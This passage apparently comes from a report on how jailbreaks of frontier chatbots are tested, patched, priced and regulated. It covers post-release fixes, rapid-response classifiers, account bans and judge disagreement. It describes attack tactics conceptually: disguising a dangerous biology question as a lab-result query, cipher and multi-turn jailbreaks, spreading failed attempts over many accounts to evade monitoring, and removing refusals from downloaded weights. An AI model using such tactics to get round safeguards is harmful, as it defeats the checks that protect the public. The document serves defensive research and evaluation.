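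The UK institute's unfinished work is more relevant to whether a universal jailbreak exists for Fable 5, because as of February 2026 its red team had eventually found one in every system it had tested. Anthropic said on June 30 that nobody had found one for Fable 5 yet, and FAR.AI found none in July using a fixed set of attacks. Anthropic has invited researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. The submissions go to Anthropic for review, so a lack of public reports wouldn't show that nobody had submitted any.

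Most of the technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which chose the outside expert, ran the comparison with weaker models and tested its own fix. Anthropic also reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, considers both the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* lists Anthropic as its only source. Anthropic's account may well be accurate, since Amazon and the government both reviewed the evidence and could have contradicted it, but people without access to the report can't check it.

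Even if every detail is correct, this one case shows only that researchers can find a narrow bypass within days of a release that followed thousands of hours of testing, and that a government may act on it. It doesn't show how often pre-release tests miss a serious weakness, or whether Fable 5's safeguards were better or worse than those of other models.

### A different system by August

A test result applies to the version the testers attacked, and Anthropic kept changing Fable 5. By June 11, two days after release, it had altered a safeguard meant to stop people from using the model to develop rival AI systems. It added the new cyber classifier later that month.

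The largest announced change was to biology. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, which let it release the model sooner but frustrated doctors, students and people asking about their own health. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), dated August 7, the company rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model fell by about 85 percent. Users can now get help with matters such as interpreting lab results. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, now Opus 5.

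Whether old test results still apply depends on what changed. If a developer only adds a filter, any prompt that the old system blocked will stay blocked, so a failed attack should still fail. Retraining or loosening a classifier may let through prompts that it used to block. Suppose a red-teamer disguised a dangerous question as one about a patient's lab results. In June, the classifier would probably have blocked it just for being about biology. Since August, the disguise has only had to resemble a permitted health question, so the attack's failure in June is little evidence that it would fail now. FAR.AI's clean result for Fable 5 in biology also predates the August change.

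Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. The company doesn't give a failure rate or describe a new search for jailbreaks, and the 85 percent figure measures only how much less often the system falls back. The change may still have been worthwhile, because the old classifier blocked much harmless use.

In September, Anthropic also changed what its safeguards block in cybersecurity. Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, allows users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Amazon's researchers needed a bypass in June to get some of what Fable 5.1 now allows, so the same test would record fewer jailbreaks on Fable 5.1 even if its classifiers were no harder to fool.

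## What defenders can do after an attack

A commercial chatbot keeps running after somebody jailbreaks it, so its developer can move again, but the one-shot Stackelberg game ends with the attacker's response. If the developer can notice an attack and fix the weakness quickly, a safeguard may only have to hold for a few days at a time. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, argue that red-teaming research should account for the developer's ability to respond, since a company that runs a model as a service can also detect malicious users and ban them.

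### What each measure changes

Developers can patch their safeguards after an attack, so the assumption that they are stuck with their first choice no longer holds. Once a developer retrains a classifier or adds a filter, the jailbreak stops working for everyone, including people who copied it. A patch can also block harmless requests from honest users, as Anthropic's June 2026 fix for Fable 5 did with some coding requests.

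Account bans invalidate the assumption that failed attempts cost nothing. Suppose an attacker is blocked 10,000 times while searching for a jailbreak, and the developer bans each account after 50 blocks. The attacker then needs 200 accounts, which would cost $4,000 at $20 each.

Identity checks make it harder for a banned attacker to return under a new identity. If they raise the price of a usable account to $200, the same search costs $40,000 in accounts alone. But honest users also have to prove who they are, and some attackers will use stolen identities.

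A developer that stores conversations does not have to recognize an attack as it happens. It can later run a new classifier over last month's traffic to find out who used a jailbreak before it was patched and what they learned. Storing conversations reduces users' privacy, and the developer can search only as far back as its records go.

Batch-level monitoring removes the assumption that the developer judges every exchange on its own.

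### Learning without overreacting

A developer who changes filters badly after an attack can do worse than one who changes nothing. In the earlier example of two filters, each attack succeeds 10 percent of the time against the matching filter and 90 percent against the other. If the developer always installs the filter that matches the previous day's attack, an attacker who alternates between role-play and translation will meet the wrong filter every day and succeed 90 percent of the time. The same attacker would average 50 percent if the developer picked either filter and kept it.

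Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009), in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, proved that a defender who learns from the whole record of attacks can compete with the best fixed defense. The result holds even if the attacker knows the defender's strategy completely and behaves irrationally, and the defender doesn't need to know what the attacker wants. But the best fixed defense may be poor, and a guarantee about repeated attacks is of little use if a single successful attack could be disastrous.

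### Rapid response

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael et al., 2024) tested whether a developer could block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. The researchers used six known methods, including one that writes requests in cipher and one that leads up to a forbidden topic over several turns. For each method, a language model read a successful example and attempted 1,000 imitations that made other harmful requests. The researchers then used the results to update the defense in five different ways.

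Retraining the safeguard classifier worked best. After one example of each attack method, it reduced the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by 99.6 percent, averaged over three models. It reduced the success rate of new variants, such as Morse code instead of a Caesar cipher, by 93.6 percent. Without the imitations, 12 percent of attacks still succeeded across the two tests combined, compared with about 1.3 percent with them. The retrained classifier refused hardly any more harmless requests. Text-matching rules written by a language model also did well on familiar attacks, but much worse on the variants.

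These results are impressive for one example per attack method. But the evaluation was static, because the researchers chose the variants in advance and nobody searched for a way past the updated classifier. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know about the defense might find ways to exploit it, and leave this to further research. They also assumed that the developer can recognize a harmful answer after sending it, and didn't measure how long that would take.

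### Later tests

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) studied jailbreaks that people shared online between February and December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2 percent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 percent nine months later. Retraining it every week reduced its average miss rate from about 4 percent to 0.3 percent, with one false alarm per 1,000 harmless prompts.

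Retraining the detector each week on its own labels worked as well as retraining it on human labels. Jailbreaks were changing slowly enough for the previous week's detector to label most of the current week's jailbreaks correctly. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers either didn't know about the detector or didn't try to evade it. An attacker who knew about it and tried to evade it could change his prompts much faster than the public jailbreaks of 2023 did.

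*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a safeguard that updates itself when it detects unusual prompts. It adapted to new jailbreaks in a median of two updates, although the slowest case took 38. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested it on six new threats. The safeguard never reacted to two of them, both kinds of misinformation, because the text looked ordinary.

Ming and colleagues also report on a system that the Chinese security company Sangfor has used in its product since April 2026. When staff confirm a new threat, they give the system at least 30 examples. Language models then write and check about 4,000 training examples, and the system retrains a small classifier. This takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, whereas Sangfor's staff used to need 40 to 90 hours. Over two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The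 exception was an attack in a language for which the models couldn't write good training data.

Some of the researchers work for Sangfor, and nobody independent has checked the results. The system handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it doesn't cover jailbreaks that develop over a conversation. The 16 to 24 hours start when staff confirm the threat, so they leave out the time it takes to notice it. Even without that time, 15 threats at 16 hours each add up to 240 hours, so if no two overlapped, customers were exposed to a known threat for about a sixth of those two months.

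### Noticing the search

An attacker may need thousands of failed attempts to find a prompt that works. The final prompt may look harmless, but defenders may be able to detect the search from the failed attempts.

Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks one harmless request in 2,000, about the rate Anthropic reported for Constitutional Classifiers++. An honest user who sends 1,000 requests should see at most one block. If blocks occur independently, the chance of ten or more is less than one in a billion. An account with hundreds of blocks is easy to spot. In practice, though, some honest users, such as virologists, will be blocked far more often than others, so the developer should review such accounts before banning them.

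The attacker can spread 10,000 failed attempts over 10,000 accounts, so no single account looks suspicious. The developer then has to connect the accounts, for instance by payment details, timing or the wording of their prompts. A program that revises its prompts a little at a time leaves thousands of similar prompts, which makes the accounts easier to connect.

Sangfor's system looks for groups of this kind. It measures how much each conversation differs in meaning from the classifier's training data, keeps those that differ most and sorts them into clusters. Once a cluster has 30 conversations, it goes to human reviewers. This can reveal a new kind of harm that no single conversation would, but an attacker who needs only five conversations will stay below the threshold.

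Piet and colleagues tested another way to find new jailbreaks, starting from a harmful answer. Their program removes the harmful request from the user's prompt, inserts ten others in turn, and checks whether the model answers them. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the program flags the prompt as a universal jailbreak. The program missed 4.1 percent of successful jailbreaks, more than the weekly retrained detector did, but it caught some unfamiliar types that the detector missed.

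Monitoring reveals little if the attacker practices elsewhere. He can develop a jailbreak on a downloaded model with similar weaknesses, then try only the most promising versions on the real target.

### Anderson's million bugs

*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) gives a well-known argument that defenders can't win by finding flaws first. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which would take a tester a billion hours to find on average. Paddy, an attacker, tests the program for 1,000 hours a year. Brian, the defender, has 10 million hours. With a million bugs to find, a tester comes across one every 1,000 hours, so Paddy finds one in a year and Brian finds 10,000. But Brian has found only 1 percent of the bugs, so there is a 1 percent chance that he has found Paddy's.

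The 2001 paper has Brian finding 100,000 bugs, with a 10 percent chance that Paddy's bug is among them, but this would require ten times as much testing as the paper gives him. *System Evaluation and Assurance*, a chapter of Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, has the figures that fit the assumptions, 10,000 bugs and 1 percent. The conclusion is the same with either set of figures. With 100 million hours of testing a year for ten years, Brian would have a 63 percent chance of finding any particular bug. Paddy would have found ten bugs by then, and the chance that Brian had found all ten would be about 1 percent.

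Anderson points out that Brian can overcome this disadvantage if one fix removes many bugs. For example, a new compiler (the program that turns source code into a working program) might eliminate every bug of a common type. Suppose the million bugs fall into equal groups, and fixing one bug fixes its whole group. If Brian has found 1 percent of the bugs at random, his chance of having fixed Paddy's is 10 percent with groups of ten, 63 percent with groups of 100, and over 99.9 percent with groups of 1,000. His chance passes 50 percent at about 70 bugs per group.

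Jailbreaks of the same type seem to overlap enough for this. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, one example was enough to block most attacks by the same method. Different types overlap much less, judging by Sangfor's results. The table lists the threats in the order Sangfor dealt with them. It shows how well the company's classifier handled each new one, on a scale from 0 to 100 that penalizes both missed attacks and false alarms.

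| New threat | Original classifier | After fixes for earlier threats | After its own fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 73 | 73 | 97 |
| Misinformation about territory | 22 | 25 | 99 |
| Misinformation that could cause injury | 61 | 70 | 99 |
| Help with gambling | 52 | 60 | 99 |
| Role-play | 84 | 87 | 98 |
| Requests in mathematical symbols | 58 | 69 | 97 |

Against each threat, earlier fixes added 3 to 11 points, whereas the fix made for that threat added 11 to 74. The fixes for the three jailbreak techniques also worked against other researchers' published versions of them. So patching one jailbreak should stop most people who make small changes to it, but not someone with a new technique.

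The result also changes if attackers and defenders look in the same places, because Anderson assumes that they search at random. If most attackers start with tricks they found online, a developer that has tested those tricks will have found the same flaws. A skilled attacker may look elsewhere. Anderson notes in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* that a program can seem very reliable after one person has tested it at length, yet a second tester can quickly find several bugs.

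Automated search speeds up both sides. In that paper, Anderson argues that making flaws easier to find helps attackers and defenders equally under fairly general assumptions. His example of a million equally obscure bugs is less even. If both sides work ten times faster, Paddy, the attacker, finds ten bugs in a year, and Brian, the defender, has missed nine of them. At 100 times the speed, Paddy finds 100 and Brian has missed 37. At 1,000 times, Brian has found practically everything. Better tools would therefore help the attacker first, and would help the defender only once he can search almost the whole program.

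Brian must find the bug before Paddy uses it, but the company behind a hosted chatbot may be able to watch an attacker use a jailbreak and then fix the flaw. This is enough if the company can tolerate the first few uses.

### What a jailbreak has to earn

If a jailbreak costs $14,000 to find and works for three days before the developer patches it, the attacker must earn more than about $4,700 a day to make a profit. The cost and duration are invented, although the cost is close to FAR.AI's lower limit for Claude Fable 5. If the developer patches the jailbreak within one day, the attacker must earn more than $14,000 that day, which would make it unprofitable for many fraudsters. Ten gangs sharing the cost would each need only about $470 a day over the original three days, but heavier use would make the jailbreak easier to notice.

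Patching does much less against an attacker who needs a jailbreak only once. If he can get the instructions he wants in an afternoon, it doesn't matter to him whether the jailbreak lasts one day or three. He pays the $14,000 either way, which is very little compared with the damage a weapon could do. Patching hinders longer projects more, because an attacker who needs 30 days of help would have to find ten three-day jailbreaks in a row, costing $140,000 if the price stayed the same.

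Vassilev, the NIST scientist who applied Gödel's work to guardrails, wants "the cost of finding new exploits" to exceed attackers' resources (Help Net Security, *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*). He recommends constant red-teaming, regular updates, and preparations to limit the damage and recover when an attack succeeds.

Vassilev's aim is stricter than making attacks unprofitable. A fraudster gives up when a jailbreak costs more than it earns, but a terrorist group may continue until it runs out of money. Shortening the life of each jailbreak reduces profits but doesn't make the next one harder to find. A patch serves Vassilev's aim only if it makes the next jailbreak more expensive. The price needed depends on the attacker, since $14,000 would stop many individuals but no government.

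### Weaker models and downloaded copies

Attackers can also choose the model that is cheapest to jailbreak. FAR.AI estimated that a cyber jailbreak of Grok 4.5 costs $206, so an attacker who chose it over a better-protected model that costs $14,000 to jailbreak would save about $13,800. When one company patches quickly, misuse can therefore move to another company's model instead of falling, unless only the best-protected models can give attackers the help they want.

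Defenders can do the least after an attack on an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The developer can publish a safer version, but it can't patch the copies people already have. It also has no accounts to ban or logs to search. An attacker can test prompts on his own computer for months without anyone seeing his failed attempts. Once he finds a jailbreak, it works for as long as he keeps the copy. If the jailbreak cost $14,000 to find, that comes to about $38 a day over a year. He may not need one, since he can edit the weights to remove the model's refusals.

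The one-shot game describes open-weight models well, because the developer cannot update the safeguards on copies that people have already downloaded. A company that hosts an open-weight model can still monitor its own customers, but an attacker with enough computing power can run the model himself. Once an open-weight model can help with some kind of harm as well as closed models can, patching the closed models will do little to prevent that harm. Until then, patching can at least delay it.

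### Harms that leave time to respond

Responding after an attack works best when each success does little damage and the attacker needs many of them. It therefore suits spam, phishing and most online fraud, as long as attackers can't get the same help from another model. For example, a developer that misses the first hundred phishing messages but stops the next million still prevents most of the harm.

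Peng and colleagues think rapid response may not be enough on its own when a single answer can directly cause substantial harm. They add that it works better if people try a new jailbreak on something mild, such as getting the model to swear, before using it for anything dangerous. It also works better if most people who discover jailbreaks mean well and use methods similar to those of malicious users, because the developer can then learn about an attack before anyone misuses it.

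Some catastrophic harms leave defenders time to respond. An attacker might get instructions for a biological weapon from a model in an hour, but obtaining materials and making the instructions work could take months. If he came back with questions whenever something went wrong, each conversation would give the developer another chance to detect him. A developer that had kept the conversations and knew who he was could also alert the police before he finished the weapon. But if he needed no more help after the first conversation, or could get it from a downloaded model, the developer would have to recognize the attack from that conversation alone.

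## What developers may claim from a red-team test

A developer that can't certify its safeguards still has to decide whether to release a model, and may have to justify that decision to a regulator. It can do so with a safety case, which *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) defines as a structured argument, based on evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. The developer breaks its main claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough to test. A red-team result supports one of these smaller claims, and the developer has to argue separately that they together establish the main one.

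The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* proposes five principles that together form a step-by-step plan for testing safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) explains how a developer could use the test results to estimate risk.

### From hours of searching to a level of risk

In the example safety case, red-teaming measures how long users would have to search for a way past the safeguards. The developer then has to work out whether that much effort would put people off. It does so with an "uplift model", which estimates how much harm the AI assistant adds to the harm that would happen anyway, measured for instance in expected deaths per year. The model has three steps:

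1. Estimate the risk without the assistant, from the time it takes to cause the harm by other means and the willingness of novices to spend that time.
2. Estimate the risk with the assistant, first without safeguards and then with them, using the red-team results.
3. Subtract the first estimate from the second.

Suppose an attack takes a novice 2,000 hours without AI and 500 hours with an assistant that has no safeguards. The red team needs 900 hours to get past the safeguards, which brings the total to 1,400. One in ten people who put in the necessary hours succeeds. All the figures in the table are invented.

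| Situation | Hours needed | People willing, per year | Expected attacks per year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 2,000 | 2 | 0.2 | – |
| Assistant without safeguards | 500 | 20 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Safeguards, attackers as fast as testers | 1,400 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Safeguards, attackers three times as fast | 800 | 12 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Safeguards, but a working jailbreak is public | 500 | 20 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

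The calculation needs the time an attacker would take, but the red team measured its own. Using the red team's time instead assumes that the testers are at least as able as the attackers. If attackers are three times as fast as the testers, the added risk is more than three times as high.

It is fairly safe to assume that a novice working alone won't search faster than a professional tester. But he doesn't need to search if someone else has published a jailbreak that still works. The developer therefore needs testers as able as the best person likely to find a jailbreak and share it, which is a much harder condition to meet.

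The red team may also have taken 900 hours because it was unlucky. If a team is equally likely to succeed in any hour, a first success after 900 hours is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with an average time to success as low as 300 hours. The same lower limit applies if the team stops after 900 hours without a success. A cautious developer should therefore use 300 hours, which gives the same total as the row with faster attackers.

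The uplift model's result depends heavily on how many people would be willing to spend a given number of hours, which a red team can't measure. Doubling these estimates would double the calculated added risk even if the safeguards stayed the same. The model is still useful because a critic who doubts an assumption can change it and see how much the result depends on it.

The effort needed for a jailbreak also varies with the type of misuse. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a summary of the UK institute's testing, reports about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. A developer that quoted five hours as the general strength of its safeguards would overstate their protection against other harmful content by a factor of about 30.

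### When two success rates can be compared

Attack success rates are still far more common than estimates of effort. Of 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 66 reported an attack success rate. Developers often use these rates to claim that a new model is safer than an old one or than a competitor's.

Chouldechova and colleagues compare such claims to a medical trial in which 65 percent of patients survive on a new treatment and 40 percent on the old one. Doctors want to know how future patients will do, so the figures matter only as estimates of survival in a wider population. Nobody would accept the comparison if the researchers had measured survival after two years for the new treatment and after three years for the old. Chouldechova and colleagues find that red-teaming studies often make this kind of mistake.

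The number of attempts is easy to get wrong. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, clearly states that its scores give the chance of a break within one attempt. On its test of help with chemical weapons, Google's Gemini 4 Neon scores 5.7 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4 percent. If OpenAI's figure had covered ten attempts per request while Google's covered one, it could have been as high as 13 percent, and Astra would have wrongly appeared easier to break than Neon.

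Two systems with the same success rate on a single attempt can also differ in how well they withstand repeated attempts, because retries help an attacker less when some requests are much harder than others. Chouldechova and colleagues saw signs of this when they varied one model's temperature. The average success rate on one attempt hardly changed except at the highest temperatures, but the chances for individual requests became much more varied. Lowering the temperature may therefore change how well a model withstands repeated attempts without changing its reported success rate.

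### What the judge counts

A success rate also depends on who decides what counts as success. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the verdict a tester wants, such as an expert's opinion on whether an answer broke the company's policy, from the verdict of the judge the tester uses.

In Wan and colleagues' review, only 5 of the 76 papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the judge.

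To measure the effect, Wan and colleagues had eight automated judges assess the same answers from two older Llama models. They also labeled some of the answers by hand. In that part of the experiment, the attack added an optimized string of tokens to each of 520 requests. The table shows the attack's success rate according to a human and two of the judges.

| Judge | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
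| Human | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

A paper that used the HarmBench classifier could have concluded that Llama-3 was the safer model, and one that used OpenAI Moderation could have concluded the opposite. The human labels show no real difference. HarmBench's classifier missed 14 harmful answers to requests for misinformation from Llama-3. OpenAI Moderation looks only at the answer, and it flagged many of Llama-3's refusals, mostly because they mentioned bombs or weapons. (The gap in HarmBench's figures could be chance, since it isn't statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.)

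The overall rate of harmful answers can look right even when most of the flags behind it are wrong. Across both models, OpenAI Moderation flagged 58 answers (5.6 percent) and the human flagged 48 (4.6 percent). But the human considered only 13 of the 58 harmful.

The reported success rate also depends on the cutoff score. With one judge that scored answers from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6 percent if scores of 3 and above counted as successes, and 1.3 percent if only 5s did. A developer could cut its reported rate by more than two thirds by raising the cutoff, without changing the model.

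The paper's first author assigned all the human labels, so they are a reference point rather than the truth. All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers, but the other 112 include most of the successful attacks. With success rates this low, a few dozen disputed answers can change which model looks safer.

Wan and colleagues trace some of the disagreement to two different questions, whether the model did what the user asked and whether the answer could cause harm. In their own labeling, they counted any steps toward a weapon, even ones that wouldn't work, but counted fake news only if it was plausible. They recommend stating such choices, checking the judge against a small set of human labels, and reporting comparisons using more than one judge.

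The same choices affect estimates of the effort needed to break the safeguards, because the judge decides when the red team has succeeded. If the judge accepts useless answers, the estimate is too low and the safeguards look weaker than they are. Missing harmful answers is the more dangerous mistake, because it makes the safeguards look stronger than they are.

### Rating the jailbreaks that people find

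In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which covers cyber jailbreaks. According to Kumari's *Explained*, the framework is meant to rank successful jailbreaks so that developers can fix the most serious ones first. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes four scores, each from zero to three.

| | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
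|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing tools and models | Close to what the model can do without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, without a redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to guide the model | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs a lot of money, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

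The first two scores measure severity, and the other two measure likelihood. The total gives a rating from low to critical, but capability gain limits how far the other scores can move it. The Forum invited comments until December 21 and advised against relying on the framework before then.

Anthropic, a member of the Forum, had proposed a similar scale in July after the recall of Claude Fable 5. Under its draft, reviewers stop scoring if the capability gain is zero. Otherwise, they can raise the final level above the calculated one, for example when a narrow technique has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it.

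Both schemes measure capability gain against what attackers can already do, so the same jailbreak can get a different score later. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it before then would have been severe, but one that does so today adds nothing, because every scanner detects the flaw. A company's jailbreak ratings could therefore fall over the years without any improvement in its safeguards. They could also fall because a competitor released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. The ratings make sense for deciding what to fix first, but they would be misleading as a record of how strong the safeguards are.

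A reviewer also has to decide whether to score a bypass on the answers somebody obtained with it or on the answers it could produce on a harder task. The bypass that Amazon reported in June might have received very different ratings under the two approaches.

The framework can't rate a safeguard that nobody has broken, so a company with no rated jailbreaks may have strong safeguards, or few people may have tried to break them. xAI isn't one of the six companies listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, although its Grok 4.5 had the most universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's test. A shared scale will be less useful if xAI doesn't use it.

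### What the law asks for

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Their providers must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. The article doesn't specify a number of tests or an acceptable failure rate. It also doesn't treat a passed test as proof of safety, since providers must separately assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents.

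Developers can point to an approved code of practice to show that they comply with the law. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) illustrates what a developer might write based on the EU's code, though METR cautions that the example may not fully follow it. A developer would be claiming too much if it presented legal compliance as evidence that its model resists jailbreaks.

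Government testers have been similarly careful. The British trade association techUK (2024) reported that the UK institute didn't intend its evaluations to label systems "safe" or "unsafe".

### False reassurance and impossible standards

Critics of red-teaming worry that people will treat it as a stamp of approval. In 2024, Feffer and colleagues found that red-teaming exercises differed widely in their purpose, methods and what happened to the results. They warned that presenting red-teaming as a remedy for every risk comes close to "security theater". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticizes companies' safety frameworks for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds and truly independent audits. Without a threshold set in advance, a developer can describe almost any test result as acceptable.

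Even careful testers can overstate a result when they announce it. The press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) said that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "did not fail once". But FAR.AI counted only universal jailbreaks as failures, so its result shows only that none of 1,500 fixed attacks was one. In August, AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentioned a universal jailbreak that had been used to get help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. This contradicts the announcement but not the test result.

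The opposite mistake is to demand proof that no jailbreak exists. No developer of a general chatbot can supply that proof, so a regulator that insisted on it would have to ban every model or ignore its own rule. The regulator also could not distinguish a model that a $58 search can jailbreak from one that survives months of expert attack.

Cryptographers rely on systems without such proof. In a joint statement in late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies wrote that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". They also said that the weaknesses had always existed, so the systems had survived years of attack despite these flaws. The world had good reasons to rely on these uncertified systems, but the evidence that they were secure was incomplete.

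Chatbot safeguards have earned much less trust by this measure. Developers replace them every few months and keep many details private, and experts often break them within hours or days.

A regulator could instead require a claim that a test can support. For example, a developer might report that three independent teams with full knowledge of the design each spent 300 hours attacking a particular version and found no universal jailbreak for biological requests. If success is equally likely in any hour, this result supports the claim, at 95 percent confidence, that similar teams would need at least 300 hours on average to find one. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* argues that evaluation results should disclose their limitations, and Kaur's template lists most of the details a reader would need. The regulator could set the required hours before the test, so that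 a developer could fail it, and require a new test whenever the developer retrains the safeguards.
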